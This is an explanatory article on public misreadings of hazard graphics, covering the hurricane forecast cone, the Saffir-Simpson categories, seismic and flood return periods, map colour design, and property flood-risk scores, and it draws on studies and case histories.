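### Charley and the thin black line

The first serious study of how people read the cone examined the 2004 season, when four hurricanes struck Florida in two months. *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) drew on interviews with television meteorologists, 101 newspaper articles, a government survey and 962 public comments. Much of the controversy concerned Hurricane Charley and the black line that the Center then drew down the middle of the cone to mark the most likely path.

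From 5 am on Thursday 12 August until 11 am on Friday, the line ran over Tampa Bay. At 2 pm on Friday the Center moved it about 100 miles south, to Charlotte County. Charley hit Punta Gorda, in that county, at about 3:45 pm with winds of 145 mph. The Center's director, Max Mayfield, replied to critics that the area had been in the cone for four days and under a hurricane warning for 24 hours. He called it "a very good forecast", and he was right by the cone's standard, since Charley came ashore inside it.

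After Hurricane Charley, the weather service interviewed about 100 people around Fort Myers and Punta Gorda. Over 90% had heard that the hurricane was going to Tampa and didn't realise they could be affected until it was too late to prepare. In the zones at risk from even a category 1 hurricane, 53% of people around Tampa Bay evacuated, compared with 31% on the southwest coast, where Charley struck. About half of those who stayed on the southwest coast said they would have left if Charley had seemed to be heading straight for them.

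In every area surveyed, a majority (57 to 68%) called the graphic very important to their decision. Broad and colleagues do not claim that the graphic caused these decisions, which also depend on official orders, transport, housing and pets. The survey also did not record which version of the cone people had seen, and television stations were redrawing it in their own styles, some without the line.

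Charley also showed that any agency with a changing forecast has to choose between revising it quickly and keeping it steady. The Center avoids large jumps from one forecast to the next because a line that swings back and forth gives conflicting guidance to the officials who order evacuations. One of its forecasters said a modest lag was far better than such swings. Two local television meteorologists saw on radar that Charley had veered and told their viewers several hours before the Center mentioned it.

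The Center made the line optional in 2007 and left it out of the default view from 2009, but after Hurricane Matthew in 2016, the weather service found that the public and its own partners were still focusing on the "skinny black line". In 2004, a commenter shown a version with dots but no line had said that they simply joined the dots in their head. It is also uncertain whether removing the line helps. In one experiment described in NOAA's review, participants in a simulated living room followed an approaching hurricane on television, radio and other media. Those whose maps included the line prepared more than those who saw only the cone, even if they lived far from the predicted path.

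### A storm that seems to grow

The residents of Charlotte County were inside the cone but paid too little attention to its width. Other readers misunderstand what the width means. *Non-expert interpretations of hurricane forecast uncertainty visualizations* (Ruginski, Boone and colleagues, 2016) compared five displays of the same forecasts: a cone with a central line, a cone without one, a cone shaded by probability, a single line, and a set of many possible tracks. Participants estimated how much damage a hurricane would do at a marked place.

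People who saw any of the three cones expected more damage along the middle of the path at a later time than at an earlier one, while those who saw the many tracks expected less damage at the later time. People who saw a cone were also more likely to report that the display showed the hurricane growing. They mistook the widening of the cone, which reflects forecasters' greater uncertainty about later positions, for growth of the storm.

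"Damage" could mean either a larger storm or a stronger one. In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) therefore asked about size and strength separately. They showed 179 students at the University of Utah either a cone or many tracks, gave them the hurricane's starting size or wind speed, and asked what it would be when the storm reached an oil rig. Neither display showed whether size or wind speed would change, so the right answer was "no change".

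Along the centre of the forecast, the students who saw the cone raised their estimates of the storm's size by 0.69 steps more than those who saw tracks. The scale had nine circles, each 30% larger than the last, so this difference amounts to a storm about 20% larger. For wind speed, the difference was 0.85 steps. Afterwards, 70% of the cone group agreed that the display showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39% of the track group. The cone's widening is meant to show only that forecasters become less certain about the path over time, but just 39% of the cone group agreed that the display showed this, compared with 53% of the track group.

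Few of these students had lived through a hurricane, so they may have been unusually easy to mislead. But the misreading is natural, because a larger shape on a map normally means a larger thing.

### Containment error at the cone's edge

Many readers also think the storm cannot go outside the cone. Evans, Broad and colleagues (2022), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”*, surveyed 2,847 Florida residents. According to Henson, nearly half thought the cone contained every path the hurricane could take, and better-educated people were sometimes more likely to misread the graphic.

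To see how wrong this is, suppose that forecast errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction. If R is the radius that contains two-thirds of the errors, the chance that the storm's centre will be at a spot r kilometres from the forecast position, compared with a spot of the same size in the middle, is

3^(−(r/R)²)

At the edge of the cone, where r = R, the chance of a direct hit by the hurricane's centre is a third of what it is in the middle. For a forecast three days ahead, R is 176 kilometres. The chance is 38% of its value in the middle at ten kilometres inside the edge, and 29% at ten kilometres outside. A family that moved those twenty kilometres would reduce its danger by about a fifth, counting only the danger from a direct hit by the centre.

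In *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories*, Witt and Clegg (2021), psychologists at Colorado State University, measured how people's decisions change across the edge of the forecast cone. They devised an animated display called "zoomies", in which 18 small squares move quickly from the storm towards the coast, each along a different possible path. Twelve of the 18 stay within the area that a cone would cover. Students repeatedly saw either a cone or the squares, along with one town on the coast, and decided whether to evacuate it. They knew that failing to evacuate could be very costly and that a needless evacuation would waste money.

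| Location of town | Evacuated, cone | Evacuated, animated tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Well inside the cone | about 95% | about 95% |
| Beyond its edge | 8% | 39% |

With the animated tracks, evacuations declined gradually with distance, but with the cone they dropped steeply around its edge, at least when the forecast was moderately or highly uncertain. The students mostly acted as though everything outside the cone were safe, even though they had been told in the instructions that it contained 67% of the predicted paths.

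With these results, containment error can be defined more exactly as judged danger falling much more steeply at a drawn boundary than actual danger does. Evacuating fewer towns further out is sensible, so the error is in how abruptly people stop evacuating them at the boundary.

The experiment was small, with twelve students taking part and only eight analysed, although each made over 200 decisions. Also, 39% is not necessarily better than 8%. The researchers did not tell participants how to weigh an unnecessary evacuation against a flooded town, so there was no correct rate, and some of the evacuated towns lay beyond even the outermost squares. In a related experiment with 15 students, people who saw the animation drew evacuation zones about 27 miles wider than people who saw the cone did, which on a real coast could put many more cars on the road.

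The steep drop seems fairly robust. Manning (2021), in *Psychology researchers offer better tool for visualizing hurricane danger*, reports that the team repeated the experiments with students in Florida, who know hurricanes much better, and got very similar results. Witt, Labe and Clegg (2022) found the same contrast when people judged whether they needed to evacuate or only prepare. With the animation, many more people in outlying places thought they should prepare, which is probably the more useful response at that distance.

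### The error that tracks cause

Replacing the cone with a set of tracks removes the edge but creates a new problem. Forecasters can run a model hundreds of times and choose how many of the resulting tracks to draw, according to *Interpreting hurricane forecast displays can be difficult for general public* (2017), a University of Utah news release. Whether a line passes through a given town is therefore largely a matter of chance, and the useful information is how densely the lines are packed in the area.

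Padilla and colleagues tested whether people understand this. They showed 43 students a set of hurricane tracks and two oil rigs about 100 kilometres apart, and asked which rig would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig closer to the centre of the forecast. When one of the tracks ran through that rig, the students chose it 99.7% of the time. When the track ran through the other rig instead, they chose correctly 64% of the time. In a repeat with 35 students who could also answer "equal damage", correct answers fell to 55% among those who picked a rig.

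When Witt and Clegg compared moving squares with still lines in a further experiment, evacuation rates were similar, even though a moving square leaves no line over a town. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing many paths rather than from the motion. Their students may also have made a version of the same mistake. As the forecast became less certain and the squares spread out, the evacuation rate for towns near the centre fell from 98% to 93%, possibly because fewer squares passed close by, whereas with the cone it rose from 93% to 97%.

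A follow-up by Witt, Labe and colleagues (2023), *Visualizing Uncertainty in Hurricane Forecasts with Animated Risk Trajectories*, found that people's judgements depended on how densely the moving icons were packed and on whether they formed one group or two. Showing two groups would have been useful for Irma, which was likely to hit one of two coasts. Because density affects people's judgements, whoever chooses the number of icons has a good deal of influence over how worried people feel.

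### Hurricane Ian

In September 2022, Hurricane Ian put southwest Florida in almost the same position as Charley had. The official track pointed to Tampa Bay, but less than 36 hours later, after veering towards the right-hand edge of the cone, Ian came ashore near Fort Myers as a strong category 4 hurricane. Ian was far larger than Charley, and its surge caused major flooding as far south as Naples, well outside the cone. Henson puts the toll at at least 161 deaths and $112 billion in damage.

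People could have misread the cone in two dangerous ways. Someone in Fort Myers who watched only the middle of the cone would have expected the storm to hit Tampa, and someone in Naples who took the cone's edge as the limit of the danger would have expected to be spared. The cone could have misled the person in Naples even if it was accurate about the storm's centre, because it was never meant to show where the water would go.

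Henson presents Hurricane Ian as one of the most dramatic lessons in what researchers call the containment effect, the mistake of reading the cone as the limit of the danger. Ian shows that a hurricane can do terrible damage outside the cone. It is weaker evidence that misreading the cone led to deaths, because Henson does not report how many of the victims had seen the graphic or relied on it. Officials also base evacuations largely on the risk of surge, so many residents should have had a second warning that did not depend on the cone.

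### The case for keeping the cone

After the 2004 season, the weather service asked the public to choose between the existing cone and two alternatives. Of the 962 people who replied, 540 preferred the existing cone, 201 a row of coloured circles and 121 a cone with dots but no line. The remaining 100 had no preference or gave an answer reviewers could not classify. Several people wrote that they were used to the existing cone and did not want it changed just because others had failed to pay attention.

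This poll measured volunteers' preferences rather than their understanding, and most of them were probably already interested in hurricane forecasts. Some complained that the alternatives showed a bigger cone, although all three cones were the same size.

A stronger argument for the present design is that sensible-looking improvements can fail. In a 2022 University of Miami study, *Exploring the Impact of Visualization Design on Non-Expert Interpretation*, Millet, Majumdar and colleagues created two new versions of the cone to remove its hard edge. One had blurred boundaries, new colours for the warnings and a short explanation of how to read the cone. The other used three grades of shading, for a 33%, 50% and 67% chance of containing the storm's centre, and moved the warnings to separate maps. The team drew on previous research and eight focus groups.

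Forty-three students then used each version to forecast the paths of nine real storms under invented names. They distributed 100 points among eight compass directions, and the researchers added up the differences between the students' answers and those of three experienced meteorologists, so lower scores were better. The average score was 41.4 for the existing cone, 45.7 for the blurred one and 43.2 for the graded one. A score of 41 means about 20 of the 100 points were in the wrong direction. The existing cone's advantage over the blurred one was the only statistically significant difference.

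Some students took the fuzzy edge to mean that the warning was less urgent. Others found the grey too faint to see. About four in five already knew the official cone, which gave it an advantage over designs they were seeing for the first time, but any replacement would face the same disadvantage with the public. The task tested where people thought the storm's centre would go. It did not test whether they felt safe beyond the edge, so the new designs might still reduce containment error.

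Nineteen of the students ranked the existing cone first, often because they already knew it, but people can recognize the cone without understanding it. All five people who explained what they thought it meant were wrong.

Defenders of the cone can argue that most people do not need to understand it in detail. Gina Eosco, a social scientist who directs a weather research office at NOAA, told Henson that the public sees the cone as an area of concern and a sign to keep following the forecast. One simple shape serves that purpose well for people inside it, but much less well for people just outside, who may conclude that they can stop following the forecast.

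A wider cone would include more of them. If errors follow the bell curve described above, circles that contain 90% of the errors have to be about 45% wider than circles that contain two-thirds. But more towns would then be inside a cone year after year, often without anything happening, and residents might learn to ignore it.

### What the Center changed, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 and 2025 the Center tested a version of the cone graphic that shows official wind alerts inland as well as along the coast. A watch means dangerous conditions are possible, and a warning means they are expected. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-27* (2026) made the test version standard from about 15 May 2026. It also introduced diagonal stripes for areas under both a hurricane watch and a tropical storm warning, and replaced the separate pattern for days four and five with a single shading for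 the whole five-day cone.

The National Hurricane Center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season* says the center added the inland alerts because users strongly supported them and social science research suggested they would help communicate the wind risk without making the graphic too complicated. The old graphic for Hurricane Milton in 2024 coloured only the Florida coast. The version redrawn in the new style shows a hurricane warning extending almost all the way across the state, including the Orlando area. Unlike the cone, the coloured alert areas show readers where to expect dangerous winds, and they can extend beyond it.

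In 2025 the Center also began to allow earlier advisories for disturbances that have not yet become tropical storms. It can now issue them, with a forecast cone, up to 72 hours before it expects strong winds or surge to reach land. Previously it had to wait until a watch (48 hours ahead) or a warning (36 hours ahead) was needed.

The biggest change, still experimental, is a second cone that the Center is publishing during the 2026 season, which should contain the storm's centre 90% of the time. It avoids most of the extra width by separating errors along the track, when a storm arrives early or late, from errors across it, when a storm drifts left or right. A circle allows equally for both, but the Center found that timing errors tend to be larger, especially four or five days ahead, so it replaced the circles with ellipses stretched along the track. Robbie Berg, who coordinates the Center's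 warnings, told Henson that the new cone is mainly longer and not much wider.

The Center chose 90% partly because its surge forecasts already show a reasonable worst case, a water level with a 10% chance of being exceeded. Berg also said that hurricanes that left the cone were surprising people. The National Hurricane Center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* invites comments until 30 November 2026, and the old cone remains official in the meantime.

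The ellipses may not contain 90% of positions. The Center says it bases their axes on the 90th percentile of each kind of error. If it used those two percentiles directly, and the errors were independent and followed bell curves, each ellipse would contain only about 74% of positions, because either kind of error can put a storm outside it. The Center presumably corrects for this, and a few seasons of forecasts will show whether the ellipses contain 90% of positions.

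Even if it does, readers who take the new cone's edge for the limit of where the centre can go will still be wrong about one time in ten, instead of one in three. That is an improvement, but it would not help people in a place like Naples in 2022, where the threat was a surge far from the storm's centre. People may also come to trust the edge more if the centre crosses it less often.

### The Saffir-Simpson categories

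News reports usually pair the cone with a number from the Saffir-Simpson scale. Herbert Saffir, an engineer, and Robert Simpson, a former director of the Center, developed the scale around 1970. It rates a hurricane from 1 to 5 by its maximum sustained wind, which in the United States means the highest one-minute average wind speed anywhere in the storm.

| Category | Sustained wind (mph) | Sustained wind (km/h) |
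|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74–95 | 119–153 |
| 2 | 96–110 | 154–177 |
| 3 | 111–129 | 178–208 |
| 4 | 130–156 | 209–251 |
| 5 | 157 or more | 252 or more |

Hurricane categories rank storms by maximum wind speed, but the steps between them are unequal. The categories cover speed ranges of different widths, and the pressure of wind on a wall grows with the square of the wind's speed, so the maximum wind in the weakest category 5 hurricane pushes about 4.5 times as hard as in the weakest category 1. Most people in a hurricane's path experience weaker wind than its category suggests, because only a small part of the storm has the maximum wind.

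Early versions of the scale also listed a typical surge for each category. The Center removed those figures in 2010 because surge depends heavily on the storm's size and the shape of the coast. Hurricane Ike, a category 2 when it reached Texas in 2008, raised the sea by 15 to 20 feet in places, while Charley, a very small category 4 storm, produced a surge of only about 6 to 8 feet. The category also does not account for rain. In 2024, floods from Hurricane Helene's rain killed more than 100 people in and around western North Carolina, far from the coast.

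A category can also distort people's sense of how likely a storm is to strike, which it doesn't measure. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, described in NOAA's review, participants thought a category 4 hurricane was more likely than a category 1 to strike every part of the map, including places outside the cone. This bias might partly offset containment error when a strong hurricane approaches, but it would leave people too relaxed about a weak storm that carries a lot of water.

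In 2021, Nadia Bloemendaal and colleagues proposed a Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale that covers storm surge and rainfall as well as wind. It rates each hazard and combines the ratings into an overall category. A hurricane with modest winds and extreme rain could therefore get a high rating, and the scale would keep the familiar style of numbering.

However, a combined category leaves out information that people need. Those threatened by surge have to leave the coast, while those threatened only by wind may be safer in a solid building than on a crowded road, and people cannot tell from a single "4" which threat they face. One number for a whole storm also cannot show how much surge and rain vary from place to place. A combined scale would need to name the main hazard next to the number, just as Binzel wanted astronomers to report the date of a possible impact next to the Torino level.

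Information about water is also probably not enough to make people think about its dangers. Before Hurricanes Isaac and Sandy in 2012, every coastal resident in a survey cited by NOAA's review knew a storm was coming, but they often overestimated the wind and underestimated the surge. In another study, mid-Atlantic coast residents saw a graphic with separate panels for the track, surge and wind. They were most worried about the wind, followed by falling trees and the size of the storm. A majority would not have evacuated in any of the eight scenarios shown, and 61% said they never or only occasionally used hurricane graphics when deciding whether to leave.

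The Center has kept the wind categories and issues separate alerts for surge. A surge warning means there is a danger of life-threatening flooding from the sea, generally within 36 hours, and a watch means such flooding is possible within 48 hours. In 2026 the Center extended these alerts to the main Hawaiian islands. Because the alerts identify the hazard and the area, residents can act on them without knowing the storm's category or their position in the cone.

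## Long-term probability maps for earthquakes, eruptions and floods

Seismologists, volcanologists and flood engineers draw maps that cover decades or centuries, so many people who rely on these maps will never experience the events they describe. Hurricane forecasters, by contrast, find out within days whether a storm stayed inside the forecast cone. Governments use the long-term maps to decide how strong buildings must be, and in recent years property websites have published similar estimates as a score for each house.

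### From faults to a map

Nobody can predict the date of an earthquake. A seismic hazard map instead shows how much shaking each place has a given chance of exceeding over a long period. Mapmakers start with the sources of earthquakes, both known faults and wider zones where earthquakes occur away from any known fault, and estimate how often each source produces earthquakes of each size. They then estimate how hard each earthquake would shake the place in question. Two earthquakes of the same size and distance can shake a town quite differently, so this estimate is a range of values with a probability for each. The results combine as follows:

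yearly rate of shaking above a = sum over all sources of (earthquakes per year × chance that one shakes the place harder than a)

Suppose an imaginary town has a nearby fault that produces a moderate earthquake once in 250 years on average, and a larger, distant fault that produces a big one once a century. Engineers usually measure shaking as peak ground acceleration, in metres per second squared (the acceleration due to gravity is 9.8).

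| Shaking exceeded | Near fault, per year | Far fault, per year | Total per year | Average interval | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 0.004 × 80% = 0.0032 | 0.01 × 30% = 0.0030 | 0.0062 | 161 years | 27% |
| 2 m/s² | 0.004 × 40% = 0.0016 | 0.01 × 5% = 0.0005 | 0.0021 | 476 years | 10% |
| 4 m/s² | 0.004 × 8% = 0.00032 | 0.01 × 0.5% = 0.00005 | 0.00037 | 2,700 years | 1.8% |

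Most national maps show the level of shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, so this town would get the colour for 2 m/s². Stronger shaking is possible there, but the map doesn't show how much stronger.

Mapmakers repeat the calculation for every point on a fine grid. They also vary the assumptions, because they don't know the earthquake rates exactly. Germany's national map shows the average of 4,040 model runs, according to *Criteria-based visualization design for hazard maps* (Schneider, Cotton and Schweizer, 2023). A reader who sees only the average cannot tell whether the runs agreed. The paper stresses that no part of Germany has zero hazard, although most of the country falls into the low classes.

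### Return periods

The return period is the average time between events of a given size. If earthquakes occur at random at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one such event in t years is

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where T is the return period. Setting P to 10% and t to 50 gives T = 50 / 0.105, or about 475 years. Engineers therefore use "10% in 50 years" and "475-year shaking" for the same thing.

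Flood engineers usually work with annual probabilities. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year, which means a 26% chance of at least one such flood during a thirty-year mortgage.

| | 1 year | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-year flood | 1% | 26% | 39% | 63% |
| 475-year shaking | 0.2% | 6% | 10% | 19% |

A century has only a 37% chance of having exactly one 100-year flood. It has the same chance of having none, and a 26% chance of having two or more.

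Engineers use "100-year flood" to mean a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, but many people take it to mean one flood per century followed by a long period of safety (American Society of Civil Engineers [ASCE], 2026). ASCE also says the calculation assumes that each year is independent of the last and that old records still represent the river's behavior. If the climate has changed or a new suburb drains into the river, the 1% estimate may be out of date.

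*Expressing flood likelihood* reports two experiments that tested whether the wording causes the misunderstanding. Participants read either a return period or a probability, were told how recently a flood had occurred, and rated how likely a flood was and how concerned they felt. Those who read the return period showed a "flood is due" effect, rating a flood as less likely just after one had happened and more likely after a long gap. The error probably does most harm just after a flood, when residents are deciding how to rebuild and whether to keep their insurance.

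Richard Vogel, a hydrologist at Tufts University, told EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy* that return periods give many people a false sense of security. Some people also assume that a 1% chance in one year means a 1% chance over a century. Replacing "100-year flood" with "1% a year" avoids suggesting that floods follow a schedule, but many people ignore a chance that small. A legend that gives the chance over a period people plan for, such as 26% over thirty years, avoids both problems, though the two experiments do not show how well lay readers would understand that wording. GFDRR's *A 100-year flood does not only happen once every 100 years* offers a tool for the conversion.

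### Colours, classes and legends

Most studies of how people read these maps recruit professionals, who are easier to find than members of the public and probably better at reading the maps. For *The influence of probabilistic volcanic hazard map properties on hazard communication*, Thompson, Lindsay and Gaillard (2015) interviewed 14 people and surveyed 110 about maps of ash from Tarawera, a volcano in New Zealand. About 29% of survey respondents were scientists, and most of the rest worked in government, emergency management, engineering or infrastructure. Nearly nine in ten respondents had a degree.

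The survey maps showed the chance of at least a millimetre of ash if Tarawera erupted. Participants saw the same data in smooth shading, in bands ten percentage points wide, and in smooth shading with labelled contour lines. They were asked to read the chance for the town of Whakatane, where the right answer was 40 to 45%. They were most accurate with the contour lines and least accurate with the shading alone. When choosing a favourite style, 62.5% chose the contour lines and 37.5% chose the bands.

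Interviewees disagreed about the edges of the bands. One scientist worried that people on either side of a boundary would see a huge difference in probability where there was none, the same containment error that occurs with the hurricane cone. An official found the boundaries useful for planning. Contour lines are a reasonable compromise because they give readers a number without an abrupt change of colour. The interviewees also disliked a map that cut the data off at the regional border, because the hazard seemed to stop there.

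More than half of the participants called the hazard at Whakatane "medium" on every version of the map, and 72% used the same word for all three, even when the percentages they had read differed. A legend with only "low, medium, high" therefore hides differences that a percentage would show.

Colour had a larger effect. On a map running from yellow to red, people thought the pale areas had some hazard. When the researchers coloured those areas blue, people thought they were safe, although the data were identical. One official wrote that government planners were unlikely to pay attention to areas in cold colours, and another mistook the blue version for a flood map. Among those who preferred one of these two schemes, 64% of the officials chose the one with blue, while 59% of the scientists chose yellow to red. Officials liked blue because it showed them where not to worry, but the scientists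 had not decided what level of risk was acceptable when they picked the colour.

Just over half wanted the legend to give both forms of the number, "25% probability (1 in 4 likelihood)", and about 15% thought that "1 in 4" made the hazard seem greater. Interviewees asked for text about the effects of ash on the face of the map, because readers lose or ignore a separate sheet. Budescu's experiments on the IPCC phrases support this request, since a key one click away did little to help readers.

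Thompson and colleagues also tested hazard curves, graphs that show the chance of exceeding each thickness of ash at one place. One graph used lines to mark the 10th and 90th percentiles of the estimate, and 12.6% of participants picked the most accurate reading of it. Over 46% took the 10th percentile to mean 10% confidence. The share who were right rose to 70.3% with a graph that shaded the same range and labelled it an "80% confidence interval". Participants saw the shaded graph second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

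Schneider, Cotton and Schweizer applied similar findings when they redesigned Germany's seismic map. The existing map has 16 classes in rainbow colours. A rainbow scale gets lighter and darker several times, so readers may see sharp changes where the shaking changes gradually. Its blues and greens suggest calm, and people who cannot tell red from green, mostly men, may confuse its classes.

The new map has eight classes, from pale yellow through red to dark brown. The researchers fixed one boundary at 0.4 m/s², the level above which Germany requires earthquake-resistant design for ordinary buildings. This boundary shows builders where the legal requirement begins, although the shaking differs little on either side. The researchers placed the other boundaries with an algorithm that groups similar values together. Another algorithm would have used four more classes to show the steep rise in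 hazard in the south-west. They rejected it because it made the danger look concentrated there, and they wanted readers to see that damaging earthquakes can happen anywhere in the country. Even designers who follow published rules on colour therefore have to decide what readers should notice.

Thirty-eight early-career researchers answered questions about both maps, and the redesign made them more aware of how widespread the hazard is. They worked in science and engineering, so their answers are weak evidence of how a homeowner would read the map.

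### Uncertainty that readers take for safety

A large earthquake sets off smaller ones, and occasionally a larger one. Seismologists can forecast how many of these aftershocks each area will have in the following week, but with wide uncertainty. The uncertainty is also lopsided, because an area forecast to have one aftershock can't have fewer than zero but could have dozens.

Schneider, McDowell and colleagues (2022), in *Effective uncertainty visualization for aftershock forecast maps*, tested whether ordinary readers understand the uncertainty in aftershock forecasts. They recruited 884 people online in California, Oregon and Washington and showed each person one of four designs. The first showed only the forecast. The second added a separate map of the uncertainty, the third faded the colours where the forecast was less certain, and the fourth replaced the forecast with two maps showing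 the lowest and highest numbers of aftershocks that were reasonably likely.

Participants read information off the map and then judged which of two marked places would have more aftershocks. In some pairs, both places had the same low forecast, but the forecast for one was far less certain. The right answer was the place with the less certain forecast, because it had a greater chance of many more aftershocks than forecast.

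| Design | Read the uncertainty correctly | Chose the uncertain place (low forecasts) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | not shown | 86% |
| Separate uncertainty map | 95% | 27% |
| Faded colours | 88% | 14% |
| Lowest and highest maps | 83% | 88% |

People with the separate map read the uncertainty most accurately but still usually drew the wrong conclusion from it. Everyone had passed a quiz covering the fact that an uncertain forecast could mean many more aftershocks. The researchers suggest that people may have discounted uncertain forecasts as unreliable, or taken the lighter colour to mean fewer aftershocks. People using the separate map or the faded colours were also more confident when they chose the place with the more certain forecast.

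Schneider and colleagues recommend the pair of maps for showing where surprises are possible, but their results are better evidence against the other two designs than for this one. The group that saw no information about uncertainty still chose the right place 86% of the time, presumably because of something else about the place's position on the map, so the pair of maps added almost nothing. The safest lesson for a legend is to give the plausible worst case in the same units as the forecast and to avoid pale colours for places where the forecast could be badly wrong.

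Officials can make the same mistake in words. In the week before an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in April 2009, a senior civil protection official urged calm and misdescribed the potential for damaging shocks. The low probability of a damaging shock did not justify that reassurance, which left residents with no reason to prepare for one.

### Flood scores and house buyers

These experiments measured what people read and judged on a screen, whereas Redfin, an American property website, tested whether flood information changes what people do. *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) reports that Redfin randomly assigned 17.5 million users to see, or not see, a flood risk score for each home. The trial ran from September 2020 to January 2021, according to Metcalfe's registration of it (2024).

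The flood risk scores come from First Street, a company that models climate risk, and go up to 10. According to Redfin's *Homebuyers With Access to Flood Risk Data Bid on Lower Risk Homes*, users who had been viewing homes with an average score of 9.5 switched to homes averaging 8.5 once they could see the scores. Similar users without the scores showed no meaningful change. In the first week, users who had started with extreme-risk homes viewed homes with 7% less risk than the control group did, and after nine weeks or more the difference was 25%.

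The difference in bids was much larger. Pro Builder, a trade magazine, reports that users who had viewed homes with an average score of 8.5 bid on homes averaging 3.9 if they could see the scores and 8.5 if they couldn't.

Fairweather and colleagues found that buyers gave up other attractive features for a lower flood risk. The response was stronger among people searching in high-risk areas and did not differ significantly between Republican and Democratic counties. The flood-risk information also changed house prices.

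A flood score is a rank, so a fall from 9.5 to 8.5 doesn't mean the danger is a tenth lower. The figures for bids cover only people who bid, and the scores may have affected who did. Fairweather and colleagues disclose that Fairweather works for Redfin and that Sandoval Olascoaga is a former employee who still does contract work for it. But the groups were very large and randomly assigned, so the scores very probably changed behaviour.

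Users in the experiment did not need to understand what a score of 9 meant. A ranking is enough to show which of two houses is at greater risk, but people deciding whether flood insurance is worth its price need to know the probability of a flood and the likely damage, which the score doesn't show.

### Zillow removes the scores

Zillow, the largest American property website, announced in 2024 that it would add First Street's scores for flood, wildfire, wind, heat and air quality to its listings. In November 2025 it removed them from more than a million homes for sale. Estate agents had complained that the scores hurt sales, and some homeowners had found no way to challenge their rating, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings*. Zillow says the change affects only how the data appear, since each listing now links to First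 Street's website, where the scores are still free. Many buyers probably won't leave the listing to look for them.

The Redfin results help explain the complaints. If flood scores affect prices, an owner can lose money whether the score is right or wrong.

The California Regional Multiple Listing Service, which supplies listings to such websites, objected on accuracy grounds. Inman's *Zillow reverses course and removes climate data from listings* (2025) reports its claim that most of the predictions had not been updated for almost five years and had clearly turned out "very wrong". According to USC Dornsife, First Street's founder, Matthew Eby, responded that the company's data had proved highly accurate in the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires. Zillow's main competitors, including Redfin, kept the data on their listings. The dispute continued in April 2026, when a letter published by Rep. Casten's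 office (2026) cited Zillow's decision.

A serious technical objection to scoring single houses is that a modeller has to know a building's foundation, whether it has a basement and how high its first floor is, as Howard Botts, chief scientist at the property data company Cotality, points out in FlowingData's *Zillow removed climate risk scores because property level modeling is not foolproof* (2025). The same flood can do very different damage to neighbouring houses, and a score for each address suggests that someone has checked these details. Bloomberg Government's *Zillow Deleting Home Climate Risk Scores Reveals Limits of Data* (2025) still describes such ratings as a big improvement on the federal flood maps, which are often outdated, so removing the scores may leave buyers with worse information.

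Neither side's evidence is enough to establish whether the scores were accurate. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 95% chance of staying dry for five years. Even at 10% a year, the chance of staying dry that long is 59%, so owners can't conclude that a score was wrong because they haven't had a flood. A fire that burns many homes rated high-risk is also weak evidence unless we know how many homes with the same rating did not burn.

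### Bad maps or bad luck

Seismologists have argued about the same problem since several devastating earthquakes struck places that their maps had shown as relatively safe. The most prominent was the magnitude 9.1 earthquake off Tohoku, Japan, in March 2011. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012) opened the dispute with *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*. Stein and Friedrich (2014) add the examples of Haiti and Christchurch, New Zealand. The 2010 Haiti earthquake, on a fault that a 2001 map had shown as low hazard, killed more than 100,000 people. In Christchurch, the shaking in 2011 was much stronger than the map had predicted for the next 10,000 years.

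Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, compared Japan's national hazard map with the earthquakes since 1979 that killed ten or more people. All of them struck in low-hazard zones, according to EARTH Magazine's *Assessing how well earthquake hazard maps work*.

Arthur Frankel of the US Geological Survey responded to the 2012 paper in *Comment on "Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it"* (2013). In *Bad Maps or Bad Luck*, Stein fairly summarizes the disagreement as whether the disasters show that the method has limits or were rare events that should not count against the maps.

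Bad luck is a more plausible explanation than it sounds. Shaking that a place should exceed once in 10,000 years on average has a 0.5% chance of occurring there in any 50-year period. Among 500 cities far enough apart to have separate earthquakes, two or three should experience it in that time even if every map is correct, and those are the cities people hear about. Choosing earthquakes by their death toll also favours low-hazard zones, because builders there have had less reason to make houses strong. This bias weakens Geller's comparison, but it still has some force, because some of those deadly earthquakes should have struck the zones that the map showed as most dangerous.

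But if every surprise counts as bad luck, no earthquake could show that a map is wrong. Stein and Friedrich mainly objected that governments were basing costly decisions on predictions that nobody had objectively tested. *Metrics, Bayes, and BOGSAT* (Stein, Brooks and Spencer, 2015) adds that seismologists had no agreed way to assess how well a map had performed.

One way to test the map is to count the places where shaking exceeds the mapped level. If that level has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, about 10% of places should exceed it over 50 years, and about 4% over 20. The mapped levels are probably too low if 30% of places exceed them, and too high if none do. Because one large earthquake shakes hundreds of towns at once, the test needs many separate regions or a very long record.

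An earthquake map can be useless even if the expected number of towns exceed their mapped shaking. Suppose each town's mapped value is meant to have a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. If a mapmaker assigned impossibly strong shaking to ninety towns out of a hundred and none to the other ten, about ten towns would exceed their values in that time, as expected. A second measure should therefore compare the mapped shaking with the strongest shaking each place had, and check that places with higher values shook harder.

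A hazard map must also be tested against earthquakes that happen after it is made. After the 2011 earthquake on Japan's east coast, the country's mapmakers raised the hazard shown on both the east and west coasts. Italy's mapmakers revised their 1999 map after an earthquake in Molise in 2002. These changes may well have been right, but if a map already takes an earthquake into account, matching that earthquake is not evidence that the map is accurate.

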